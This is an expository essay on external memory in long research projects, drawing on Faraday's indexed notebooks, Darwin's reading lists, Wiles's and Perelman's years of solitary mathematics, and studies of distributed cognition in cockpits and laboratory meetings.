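Of the explanations for why breaks of a few minutes help, forgetting seems the most likely to apply to longer breaks, since wrong approaches have more time to fade. But useful details fade too, and a researcher who forgets why earlier attempts failed may spend weeks repeating them. Written notes can preserve those reasons, though rereading them may also revive the mistaken assumption that the break had weakened. None of these experiments tested whether it does, but a researcher returning to a problem after a long break could work on it for a day before opening the old notes.

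## Research notebooks as external memory

Written records are the most obvious way to carry a problem from one day's work to the next. They are a kind of external memory, a store outside the head that a person consults while thinking. No long-term experiment has compared scientists who keep notebooks with scientists who don't, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of the papers that particular scientists left behind. Michael Faraday, the English physicist who discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, probably left more laboratory notes than any other great scientist.

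### Faraday's records

The psychologist Ryan Tweney estimated that Faraday recorded about 30,000 experiments, including failures, in the main laboratory notebooks he began keeping around 1820. On 25 August 1832 Faraday started numbering the entries from 1, and by 6 March 1860 he had reached 16,041. He also numbered the paragraphs of his published *Experimental Researches*, and he explained in a preface of January 1855 that its index refers to those numbers instead of pages.

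Part of Faraday's motive was his bad memory, which he was already complaining about at age 30 in an 1822 letter to the French physicist André-Marie Ampère. The numbers helped him find an entry only if he knew which number to look up, so he kept other records too. Tweney sorted the whole collection into five groups.

| Record | Form | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notebooks | Dated entries, numbered from 1832 | What he did and what happened |
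| Idea books | Undated notes by topic, mostly from the 1820s | Speculations and experiments to try |
| Loose slips | Strips of about 1 by 10 cm, usually with one line of writing | A heading with entry numbers, or a single idea |
| Retrieval sheets | Large sheets of headings, some made by pasting slips together | Finding everything on a topic |
| Work sheets | Tables, outlines and rough notes | Preparing a paper |

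Faraday left blank spaces in his idea books and changed some entries long after he had written them. Unlike a chronological notebook, which grows only at the end, an idea book let him add to any topic at any time. The IET, a British engineering institution that published his idea book of 1822, describes it as a place to explore possibilities and questions rather than simply to record laboratory work. After about 1832 he seems to have replaced the idea books with slips and sheets of paper. Some sheets indexed notebook entries, and others listed the indexes under broad headings such as "Electrochemical decomposition XXIV". Late in his career he still went back to experiments more than ten years old, according to *Faraday, Michael* in the New Dictionary of Scientific Biography.

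Faraday must have indexed his notebooks as he went along, beginning no later than 1832. Thomas Martin, who edited the notebooks for publication in the 1930s, thought the index material was a late attempt at a general index, which would have been no use to Faraday during most of the research. Tweney and a colleague checked this with watermarks, because some of Faraday's paper shows its year of manufacture. A watermark gives only the earliest possible date for the writing, since paper can be stored for years. But if Faraday had compiled the index at the end of his career, he would have listed his experiments from the 1830s on paper from the 1850s. The two researchers found instead that the later the paper, the higher the entry numbers on it.

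### From an experiment to a draft

An iron needle hung between the poles of a magnet turns to line up with them. In 1845 Faraday found that glass and bismuth settle at right angles to that line, and he called such substances diamagnetic. He wanted to know whether the force on them followed an inverse-square law, in which doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The German physicist Julius Plücker had argued that it did not. The forces were so weak that Faraday needed a very sensitive torsion balance, which measures a force by the twist it produces. He spent July to mid-November 1852 modifying and calibrating one. That work fills 990 notebook entries (12,020 to 13,009), more than anyone can hold in mind.

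Suppose he found one August afternoon that hanging the balance a certain way made it drift. He probably made a rough note in the laboratory and wrote it up clearly the same day as a numbered entry. Then or soon afterwards, he wrote a few words and the entry's number on a slip. (A real heading, from a later project, is "galvanometer suspension to revolve, 15476".) He could later put that slip next to others about drift from September and October, and paste the group onto a sheet.

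He used the slips again when he started on a paper about the balance. In the methods section of the surviving, unfinished draft, he pasted slips down the left-hand pages and wrote the matching text on the right. The slips refer to some 200 entries or runs of entries, mostly out of chronological order. They vary in colour and size, so he had not written them all at one time. Judging from the paper, paste and handwriting, he seems to have settled the order of the section by arranging the slips before he wrote the text.

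Faraday put the introduction together differently, by cutting up paragraphs and pasting them in a new order. He used only a few slips there because, according to Tweney, he knew the theory well enough to do without them. The results section never got beyond tables, loose slips and an outline with large gaps.

The paper Faraday published in 1853 concentrates on theory and results. It reduces the draft's long account of controls and calibration to one paragraph, perhaps because the physicist John Tyndall had already covered them. Faraday asserted in the draft that every diamagnetic substance has its own "magnetic capacity", but he treated this as unsettled in the published paper, and readers in 1853 could not have known that he had changed his mind.

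Faraday's records helped with all four jobs that long research requires. The notebooks stored results, the indexes helped him find them, and the slips let him reorganise them. Lists helped him choose what to do next. One of them, "Subjects to work & think out", is a sheet of 23 topics bound in the same volume as the draft. He crossed out four of the topics, but never number 8, the torsion balance.

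### What Faraday had to remember

To test how much one of Faraday's retrieval sheets contains by itself, Tweney photocopied every notebook entry it listed and pasted the copies in order on larger sheets. The result should have read something like a rough essay if the sheet had captured Faraday's thinking on the topic, but Tweney learned very little from it. The selection made sense only when he read each entry with the entries around it and with a wider view of the topic.

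Faraday could use the same sheet because he had done the experiments. A heading of a few words could remind him of a whole afternoon's work, much as a place in a retrieval structure brings back a group of digits. Tweney had the cues without the memories, and an AI instance that opens notes from an earlier session may be in the same position. But reading the surrounding entries helped Tweney, so they must have contained some of the knowledge he was missing. The test was informal, with one sheet and one reader a century and a half later. A physicist of Faraday's time might have done better.

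Two researchers had the same difficulty in another analysis of the notebooks. They divided Faraday's entries into states (roughly, what he knew at some point) and operators (what he did to get from one state to the next). Independent coders could reliably tell the two apart. When the researchers tried to classify the operators more finely, they agreed only about 60% of the time, and repeated attempts to improve the categories did not help. They thought the judgements probably depended on knowing the physics and what Faraday was trying to do, which the entries often leave out.

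Faraday sometimes failed to use his own notes. On 5 November 1849 he wrote to the Italian physicist Carlo Matteucci that he had spent six full weeks on experiments and got only negative results. Looking back through his notes, he then found that he had obtained the same results eight or nine months earlier and had entirely forgotten them. The forgetting bothered him more than the wasted labour. Aghayeva notes in *A Brief History of Lab Notebooks* that he repeated forgotten experiments more than once. He had recorded his failures, as a careful researcher should, but an index helps only someone who suspects there is something to look up, and in September 1849 Faraday did not.

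By 1857 the problem was much worse. Faraday, then 65, wrote to his friend Barlow that he could not remember his conclusions from one day to the next and had to think everything out many times over. Writing did not help, he said, because "what is written down is itself forgotten". His decline may have affected more than his memory, so the letter can't show what memory loss alone did. But he could no longer make one of the best filing systems in science work for him, even though he was still adding numbered entries to it.

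### Newton's rings

Other scientists' notes show other details missing from their finished work. Isaac Newton's Waste Book began as his stepfather's collection of religious extracts. Newton found it partly empty on a visit home in 1664, filled it with mathematical problems and sketches of experiments, and returned to it for the rest of his life. Aghayeva describes it as an extension of his mind and the foundation of his *Principia*.

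His notes on optics allow a closer comparison with a published book. If a lens rests on a flat piece of glass, coloured circles appear around the point where they touch. In notes from about 1671, Newton first assumed that light consists of particles and deduced that the areas of successive circles should increase by equal steps. The geometry is simple. At a distance *r* from the point of contact, the gap under a lens with radius of curvature *R* is about

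*r*²/(2*R*)

If each new circle appears where the gap has widened by a fixed amount, then *r*² and the area π*r*² each grow by a fixed amount from one circle to the next. Newton measured the diameters and found that their squares rose by equal steps.

Newton published this work in *Opticks* (1704). The book opens with a promise to prove the properties of light by reason and experiment rather than explain them by hypotheses, and it omits the physical models that had guided him. He also seems to have thrown away most of his raw measurements after writing up each study, so even his private notes are partly a finished account.

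### Darwin's reading

Charles Darwin speculated boldly about how species change from the first of his transmutation notebooks, which he began in 1837 and which includes a sketch of species branching like a tree. Yet in the introduction to *The Origin of Species*, he wrote that he worked for five years before he allowed himself to speculate. The notebooks also contain a passage on Thomas Malthus, dated 28 September 1838, and Darwin spent months afterwards working out what it meant. His autobiography gives the impression that natural selection struck him when he read Malthus on population that year.

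He also kept a list of the books he read between 1837 and 1860, on average one every ten days. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction works on it. They had a computer describe each book as a mixture of 80 topics, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together. They then measured how surprising each book was, given what Darwin had read before:

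*D* = Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in the earlier reading and *q*ᵢ is its share in the new book. Suppose there are only two topics, and Darwin goes from a book that is 80% geology and 20% barnacles to one with the proportions reversed. The surprise is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2), or 1.2 bits. If his past reading averaged half geology and half barnacles, the surprise relative to that average is only about 0.28 bits. A reader can therefore make large jumps from one book to the next while staying close to the average of their past reading.

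The model used no facts about Darwin's life, yet it placed a change in his reading at 16 September 1854, when he began to make bigger jumps from one book to the next. Darwin wrote in his journal that he began sorting his notes on species on 9 September, a week earlier. So his reading became more varied as he began to pull twenty years of material together, although standard theories predict that people explore first and concentrate later. The support for a break at that date is modest, because adding it made the data only 14 times as likely and gave the model three more adjustable numbers.

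The model gave stronger evidence for a change in May 1846, when Darwin's reading moved into less familiar subjects. He dated the start of his long study of barnacles to 1 October of that year, and Murdock and colleagues suggest that he was unsure of his plans in the months between. If they are right, his reading list recorded a period of indecision that his own chronology leaves out.

The same group used this measure to study why Darwin finished a long essay on his theory in 1844 but did not publish until 1859. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo found in *The Development of Darwin's Origin of Species* (2018) that the published book was closer to everything he had read by 1859 than the 1844 essay was to everything he had read by 1844. They conclude that his reading in those fifteen years contributed to the book, so he was working for at least part of the delay. That is probably true, but the measure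 is only weak evidence for it, because as a reading list grows, its average covers more topics, and most books on natural history would then look less surprising against it. In *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), Murdock presents the method as a supplement to close reading.

### Krebs and the ornithine cycle

The biochemist Hans Krebs started work at Freiburg in April 1931, and by the following year he had published his first major discovery, the ornithine cycle, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers. The cycle explains how the liver turns poisonous ammonia into urea. In the form Krebs proposed, it has three steps:

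- ornithine takes up carbon dioxide and ammonia and becomes citrulline;
- citrulline takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine;
- arginine splits into urea and ornithine, which can start again.

In a published paper, the discovery of the urea cycle looks like an idea with experiments to support it. The historian Frederic Holmes went through Krebs's notebooks and found that the key result came before the idea. Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit were testing how various substances affected urea production in slices of liver. In November 1931 they added ornithine, and the slices made far more urea from ammonia. Krebs did not arrive at the cycle until the following spring, so for several months the notebooks had to preserve a result that he could not yet explain.

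Holmes combined the notebooks with published papers, letters and, where possible, interviews, according to a review of his book *Investigative Pathways* (American Scientist, 2005). The combination matters because notebooks record the order of experiments but often omit the reasons, which scientists remember even though they often get the order wrong. *Reworking the bench* (Holmes, Renn and Rheinberger, 2003) collects studies of this kind on Krebs and Henseleit, Pavlov and others.

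### How reliable the notebooks are

Even a notebook can be a tidied account. Faraday's entries are in neat handwriting with few corrections, and the pages have no chemical stains. He told students to write down results at the bench, because by the end of the day they would struggle to recall the order of events and could no longer recheck anything. He apparently didn't quite follow this advice himself. If he waited even a few hours to write, he could have forgotten a wrong guess he had made and dropped that morning. But he recorded so many failures and poor measurements that he can't have tidied very much.

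Historians can recover some of what the written entries leave out. Tweney (2018) describes how David Gooding studied Faraday's notes from 1821, when Faraday discovered that a wire carrying a current would circle a magnet. Gooding also repeated the experiments, which can show what the writer of a short entry took for granted. Faraday left more than 600 specimens from his 1856 research on thin gold films, keyed to his notebook entries.

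Notes can also be hard to date. Faraday's are unusually easy to put in order because he numbered them, but scholars still disagree about when Darwin wrote an undated outline of his theory. One placed it in 1839, and most others between his essays of 1842 and 1844. Murdock and colleagues found that the outline's mixture of topics was further from the *Origin* than either essay's, which slightly favours the early date if each draft came closer to the final book than the one before.

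Some of Faraday's records are missing. The editors of his letters looked for the notes he had forgotten in 1849 and found none for that period in his published diary. Either he kept them somewhere else or they are lost. Other people have also rearranged what remains. The volume with the torsion-balance draft went to the binder only after Faraday's death, and somebody else pasted up some of his slips.

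All of these people are famous, which makes it hard to tell how much their notebooks helped them. Many forgotten scientists may have kept equally thorough notes. Private indexes were common, and Harvard Library's *Science in Notes* calls the classified index of medical journals that the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes kept in the nineteenth century absolutely typical. Some successful scientists also worked without their own notebooks. Aghayeva reports that Ivan Pavlov kept none for years while he headed a large laboratory, relying on a prodigious memory and his assistants' notes. These cases show how a notebook can support long research, but we can't tell from them how much less Faraday would have discovered without one.

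### Part of the mind, or an aid to it

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can literally be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was available in her memory. Otto's notebook plays the same role for him, so they conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up, even though the information was on paper.

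Clark and Chalmers count only some records as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, gets information from it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the information in the past.

Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a thing can be closely connected to thinking without being part of it, just as a pianist needs a piano to play a sonata but the piano is not part of the pianist. They also point out that human memory has features that paper lacks. For example, people remember new material better when it connects with what they already know, and they blend similar memories, whereas a page stores every sentence the same way.

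It is doubtful that Faraday's notebooks as a whole meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. He trusted them and often copied wording from them straight into his papers, but he did not consult them routinely, or he would not have lost six weeks in 1849. The slips in front of him while he wrote about the torsion balance are a better candidate. He used them constantly, and he could move them around to try out an order for 200 entries, which he could not have done in his head. Tweney therefore treats the slips as an essential part of Faraday's thinking, and the draft is good evidence that they were more than a store of facts.

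Faraday's papers raise a problem for the example of Otto. Otto's notebook works because he needs only a simple fact and never forgets to look. In 1857 Faraday had a failing memory and a far better notebook, but he needed it to supply the conclusion of an unfinished piece of research. To use that conclusion, he would have had to remember reaching it and then understand it again. The papers cannot settle the philosophical question, though, because the two sides could agree on every detail of what Faraday did and still disagree about where his mind ended.

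## Multi-year solitary work in mathematics

Mathematics offers some of the clearest cases of one person staying with a problem for years, because mathematicians need no laboratory and other people can check the text they produce. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is among the best documented. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) opens with a dated history of the work that includes his wrong turns. Wiles published this history the year after he finished the proof, whereas Poincaré described the insight he had boarding an omnibus 28 years later.

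### From Fermat's equation to elliptic curves

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles found it in a library book when he was ten, and tried to prove it as a teenager and again as a student. In NOVA's interview *Solving Fermat*, he says he put it aside when he became a researcher because the available techniques were 130 years old and he could have spent years getting nowhere.

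What brought him back was a link to elliptic curves, which are the solutions of equations such as *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*². Take a prime *p*, count the pairs (*x*, *y*) that solve the equation when only remainders after division by *p* matter, and subtract the count from *p*. For the primes 2, 3 and 5 there are four solutions each time, which gives −2, −1 and 1. Now multiply out

*q*(1 − *q*)²(1 − *q*¹¹)²(1 − *q*²)²(1 − *q*²²)²(1 − *q*³)²(1 − *q*³³)²…

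The result begins *q* − 2*q*² − *q*³ + 2*q*⁴ + *q*⁵, and the coefficients of *q*², *q*³ and *q*⁵ are again −2, −1 and 1. The match continues for every prime. The product is a modular form, a function with many symmetries. Mathematicians call an elliptic curve modular if its counts match the coefficients of a modular form in this way. A conjecture that grew out of work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s and 1960s held that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

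Rognes (2016), in *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I*, sketches the link in a few lines. Gerhard Frey noticed that a solution of Fermat's equation would give an elliptic curve

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ⁿ)(*x* + *b*ⁿ)

and suspected that this curve could not be modular. Ken Ribet proved him right in the summer of 1986. Anyone who could show that all curves of this type are modular would therefore have proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

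Wiles heard the news from a friend and started at once. The conjecture was mainstream mathematics, so even partial results would be worth having. According to the biography that accompanied his Abel Prize (2016), he happened to have specialised in the two subjects it required.

### Seven years of changing methods

Wiles planned to match a curve with modular forms in stages. He wanted to show that the curve's counts agree with those of some modular form modulo 3 (leave the same remainder after division by 3), then modulo 9, then modulo 27, and so on. Different numbers can agree modulo some powers of 3, as −2 and 7 do modulo 3 and modulo 9 but not modulo 27, while numbers that agree modulo every power of 3 must be equal.

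| When | What Wiles did | What he drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 1986 | Started with powers of 2 | His own earlier research |
| Some months later | Switched to powers of 3 | A theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, which supplied the first stage |
| Late 1980s | Restated the problem as whether two algebraic structures (rings) are the same | Ideas of Mazur and Hida |
| Spring 1991 | Found a numerical test for whether they are the same | A paper by Kunz that had struck him years earlier, and work of Tate |
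| August 1991 | Dropped his own way of completing the argument for a new one | A construction by Flach |
| May 1993 | Handled the curves that the method missed by using 5 in place of 3 | A paper by Mazur |

Wiles regards the 1991 test as the turning point of the proof. It also let him show for the first time that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular, which would have been an important theorem even if he had stopped there.

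Wiles worked in secret because he thought spectators would ruin his concentration. For years he told only his wife, and he had nobody to discuss the whole plan with. But he kept reading, and nearly every step in the table used something another mathematician had published. He also gave one piece of the theory to a student, Ravi Ramakrishna, who worked on it from 1989 to 1991.

In early 1993 Wiles told a Princeton colleague, Nick Katz, about his work and presented part of the argument as a graduate course so that Katz could sit in and check it without anyone guessing the purpose. The students, who didn't know what the calculations were for, stopped coming. Wiles announced the proof in three lectures in Cambridge, England, from 21 to 23 June.

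### The gap and the abandoned method

The course had not exposed an error in the part that extended Flach's method. Katz and Luc Illusie then read that part critically, and their questions led Wiles to the problem in the autumn of 1993. He told NOVA the error was so subtle that a mathematician would need two or three months with the manuscript to understand it.

Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994. They failed to repair the argument, then tried a new one with powers of 2 and were stuck again by the end of August. Taylor still thought Flach's method might be saved, so Wiles took a last look at it in September, if only to state exactly why it failed. On 19 September he suddenly saw how to complete the approach he had abandoned three years earlier. He and Taylor checked the details over the next few days.

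A break from the old approach would probably not have been enough, because Wiles still lacked several necessary pieces when he dropped it in 1991. He first noticed the special primes needed for the final argument in the autumn of 1992, while trying to extend Flach's method. At the Cambridge conference, Ehud de Shalit told him about a relevant result. In February 1994 Henri Darmon urged him to present an older part of the work, and in the resulting lecture Wiles switched to the special primes almost without noticing. He writes that he ignored Darmon's advice to reconsider the old argument, but that it surely influenced him. The remaining idea, an infinite sequence of well-chosen primes, came from a proof he had worked out before he started on Fermat.

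Wiles turned for a time to Flach's method, which failed to give a proof but supplied part of the solution. He worked mostly alone for the first six and a half years and with close help for most of the last two.

### Perelman and the Ricci flow

Poincaré asked in 1904 whether a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton proposed an equation, the Ricci flow, that smooths out a space somewhat as heat spreads through metal. Under this flow, a perfectly round three-dimensional sphere of radius *r*₀ has at time *t* a radius *r* given by

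*r*² = *r*₀² − 4*t*

so small spheres vanish sooner than large ones. A space shaped like a dumbbell is a problem, because its thin neck can pinch off before the two ends have become round. Hamilton worried even more about another kind of trouble spot, which he called a cigar.

Grigori Perelman learned about these obstacles from Hamilton himself. Nasar and Gruber (2006), in *Manifold Destiny*, describe how Perelman questioned Hamilton after a talk in Princeton and again during his own fellowship at Berkeley, which began in 1993. Perelman was an expert on a different kind of geometry, the geometry of Alexandrov spaces, and realised that one of his papers might help. In 1995 he turned down several American job offers and returned to the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg, which paid him less than $100 a month. He had few duties there, and he told a friend that his American savings would last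 him the rest of his life.

In 1996 Perelman wrote Hamilton a long letter proposing a way around the obstacles, hoping to work together. Hamilton did not reply. "So I decided to work alone," Perelman said. He used the internet to follow other people's work but showed nobody his proof until he posted the first 39 pages in November 2002. By July 2003 he had posted the rest, in which he removed the necks by cutting the space and patching the edges. He had already proved that cigars can't occur. His contact with Hamilton had given him a precise statement of what was missing, and he worked on it for about six years after the letter, though the interview does not show how much of that time went to this problem. Perelman said he liked to work on several at once.

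### Zhang and the gaps between primes

Yitang Zhang had much less support. After his doctorate in 1991, he could not find an academic job and spent about seven years doing odd jobs, including keeping the accounts of a Subway sandwich shop. In 1999 he got a post teaching calculus at the University of New Hampshire. Wilkinson (2015), in *The Pursuit of Beauty*, reports that the head of department occasionally had to remind him that the post was not permanent.

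Around 2010 Zhang began working on whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes within some fixed distance of each other. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come close to a proof in 2005. Their method would have worked if mathematicians could show that primes are spread slightly more evenly among sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33 than an established theorem guarantees. Zhang searched for an approach for about two years and began to worry that there was none.

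On 3 July 2012, on holiday at a friend's house in Colorado, Yitang Zhang went into the garden to look for deer and saw how to solve the problem he had been working on. He says in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey* that he had not managed to stop thinking about it and was still asking himself how to cross "this one small gap", so the insight does not seem to have come from incubation. He had brought no notes or computer, but he had reduced the problem to something he could hold in his head.

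Zhang then spent months writing out and checking the argument, since nobody he knew could check it. The *Annals of Mathematics* accepted his paper three weeks after he submitted it in April 2013. The paper proves that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. James Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher, soon found a much more elementary proof.

### Three efforts that fell short

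Zhang also worked for years on Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would spoil many estimates about primes. He posted a paper on them in 2007 that fell short of a proof, and the encyclopedia article *Yitang Zhang* lists another attempt from 2022, which also left the problem open. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) discusses the recent work that rules such zeros out, and the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase, 2026) credits the solution to OpenAI.

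Hamilton, the second case, invented the method used to solve the Poincaré conjecture. He had a professorship and the encouragement of Shing-Tung Yau, one of the world's leading geometers. By Yau's count he worked on it for 25 years. *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006) notes that he proved, under limiting conditions, that the pieces left by the flow have only the expected shapes. But Perelman saw no sign of progress after early 1992.

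Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, after developing much of the necessary theory himself. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *d*, the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers. For 1 + 8 = 9, *d* is 2 × 3 = 6, so *c* is larger than *d*. The conjecture is that *c* exceeds *d*¹⁺ᵋ in only finitely many cases, however small the positive number *ε*.

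Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected in 2018 that one crucial step in Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture does not follow. *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining supporters as a small group in Kyoto and Nottingham. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position and presents a broader theory that he says includes Mochizuki's. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, blames a vicious circle in which people won't study the long papers until they trust the theory, and can't come to trust it without studying them. He hopes to break the circle with a version that a computer can check. In April 2026 he was early in the first of five planned stages.

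### The missing failures

These three failures are famous, but far more people must have spent years on a problem and left nothing a journalist would write about. Nasar and Gruber report that someone announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture nearly every year for a century. The *Annals* has an archive of unpublished papers with claimed solutions to practically every known problem. The journal accepted 37 of the 915 papers it received in 2013, but a journal can reject a correct paper for being too minor, so these figures don't give a failure rate.

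Many good mathematicians also never begin such work. When asked why he had not tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, David Hilbert said he would need three years of study first and couldn't spare them for "a probable failure" (Singh, *Who is Andrew Wiles*).

Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each spend seven years on a famous problem, 900 of them are obsessed with it, and 1% succeed whether they are obsessed or not. Ten will succeed, and nine of those will be obsessed. Anyone who interviews only those ten is likely to conclude that obsession leads to success, though here it makes no difference. Storytellers add to this bias. Singh, in *Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes the television documentary about Wiles as a film about childhood dreams, obsession, failure and triumph, and a Hollywood studio wanted to make a feature film of it.

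### Testing the explanations

Strong motivation doesn't explain success well. Zhang was as stubborn about Landau–Siegel zeros as about gaps between primes, and Mochizuki has defended his proof for fourteen years. Motivation probably explains why a person is still working in the sixth year, but it can also keep someone on the wrong method. The prospect of prizes doesn't seem necessary. Perelman refused the Fields Medal and a million dollars while he and his mother lived on her pension of $160 a month, according to Forrest.

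Secure employment is no better an explanation, since Hamilton and Mochizuki had it and Zhang did not. Uninterrupted time is more plausible. Perelman had few duties, and Zhang was in his office every day of the week from about eight or nine in the morning until six or seven. After his success, Zhang told Quanta Magazine (*After Prime Proof, an Unlikely Star Rises*, 2015) that he was tired and wished he could spend less time "being a star". But people without enough time may never get far enough to be noticed, so these cases can't show how much time is enough.

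A problem that breaks into lemmas suits a small working memory. Wiles told NOVA that he didn't need a desk when he had one particular thing on his mind, and he often worked while walking by a lake. Lemmas also let one mathematician continue another's work, as Perelman did when he took up the problem of cigars and necks in Hamilton's work on Ricci flow. But Mochizuki's theory also has many separate parts, and he says nobody disputes most of the earlier ones. The disagreement is about a single step, and the undisputed parts don't prove the abc conjecture without it.

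A reliable way to check each step best separates the accepted proofs from Mochizuki's. This is partly circular, because mathematicians accept a proof when it survives checking. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argues that reasoning which convinces only its author isn't a proof. But checking also matters during the work. Wiles believed from the autumn of 1992 that the flawed part was complete, and he worked on the remaining cases for months before anyone found the error. Zhang checked his successful paper alone for months and got it right, but he had also posted a faulty one. A mathematician can evidently go longer without company than without a second reader. Software can now do some of that reading, and Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes a machine-checked proof of the theorem Wiles worked on.

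The best evidence concerns tools, because Hamilton and Perelman worked on the same problem with the same basic method, but Perelman brought results from another branch of geometry. He once asked Hamilton whether he knew one of them, and later realised that Hamilton had not understood him. Wiles's special primes and earlier research played a similar part. Hamilton and Perelman also differed in many other ways, which limits the comparison. As Mochizuki's case shows, the more unfamiliar tools a mathematician invents alone, the fewer people can check the result.

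## What literature, collaborators and teaching contribute

Even Zhang, who worked about as alone as a mathematician can, started from a method that others had published and needed referees to confirm his result. Most scientists depend on other people every day. The theory of distributed cognition treats a group and its tools as one system, because the memory and reasoning that a task requires can spread over several people and objects. Hollan and Hutchins include in the system anything that takes part in the process, wherever it is.

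### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner slowing to land must extend its slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. If it slows too much before they are out, the wing stops producing enough lift. The safe speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from flight to flight, and the crew needs them during the busiest minutes of the journey.

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the two pilots of an MD-80 jet keep track of the speeds they need for landing. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and opens a booklet of cards at the matching page. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and 128 for landing. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds, and each pilot slides small markers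 to those speeds around the rim of a dial. After that, neither pilot has to recall a number, because they can change the slat and flap settings when the needle nears a marker. The orange marker at the target landing speed is about ten knots wide, so pilots can also use it in a way the engineers had not planned: if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target.

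Hutchins argues that the markers let the pilots look at a dial instead of remembering and subtracting. In his view, the pilots' own memory doesn't improve, and the memory for the speeds belongs to the cockpit as a whole. Philosophers who deny that a notebook can be part of a mind would presumably object to that wording, but the procedure works the same either way.

The system also catches errors, because each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card. If the card is the wrong one, the dials will match and the mistake will go unnoticed unless somebody compares the card with the weight display. The paper explains how such a system works, but although Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights, it simplifies the procedure and does not count errors, so it doesn't show how often the system fails.

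A flight crew also knows in advance exactly what it will need to remember. Nersessian, Kurz-Milcke and colleagues (2003) add in *Research Laboratories as Evolving Distributed Cognitive Systems* that a crew's equipment and knowledge stay much the same during a flight, while a laboratory's keep changing.

### Published results

The scientific literature reduces how much a researcher has to keep in mind. Someone who uses a published theorem has to check that its conditions hold, but doesn't have to go through the proof again or remember it. Wiles took the first stage of his argument from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, and a reader can follow that step by treating the whole theorem as one chunk. This is only safe if the theorem is true, so researchers rely on the people who checked the proof.

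The literature records successes much better than failures. Faraday's paper on the torsion balance left out most of his troubles with calibration. When ten researchers have tried something and failed, the next one to try it will often find no record of their attempts.

A relevant result is also hard to find when a researcher doesn't suspect that it exists. Molecular biologists have a partial solution, which the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes in *How scientists think* after spending a year in four leading American laboratories. A biologist with an unfamiliar gene searches a database for genes with similar sequences. If a malaria gene resembles a clam gene whose function is known, the malaria gene may have the same function. Of the 57 comparisons with other organisms that Dunbar recorded, 31 came from such searches, which didn't require anyone in the room to remember the other gene. The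 method works because all genes are written in the same four-letter code, and there is nothing comparable for most ideas.

### Laboratory meetings

Dunbar spent the first four months looking for where new ideas arose, and settled on the weekly laboratory meeting, in which one member presents recent results and the others ask questions. For each project, he recorded the meeting and interviewed the presenter before and after it. Coders then went through the transcripts statement by statement, and independent coders checked their work.

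In four meetings of one immunology laboratory, the scientists reported results from 70 experimental conditions. They had made predictions for 40 of these, and 18 of those 40 results (45%) were unexpected. Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had plenty of both expected and unexpected results, so 45% is not a general rate. But Times Higher Education reports that after six years of recordings, he estimated that more than half of experiments had unexpected results.

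The group spent most of its time on the surprises. The coders counted 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected results, nearly ten each, and 23 about the 22 expected ones, about one each. Twelve of the 18 surprises led somebody to propose a new hypothesis. People in psychology experiments usually do worse, because they tend to ignore evidence against their first idea. The scientists also tended to ignore such evidence in one situation, when a surprise came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption.

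Colleagues also changed what presenters concluded. In an HIV laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of those conclusions. About 30% of the inferences in that laboratory combined premises from more than one person. These counts show that the group reasoned together, but they don't measure whether the revised conclusions were more often right.

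Much of what people contributed was memory. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Only two came from outside biology, and scientists used both to explain something, not to suggest a new idea. When they drew an analogy to an earlier case in the same organism, it was usually an experiment from their own laboratory. Dunbar and Blanchette add, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, that scientists often choose analogies for their underlying structure, while participants in many memory experiments choose them for surface features.

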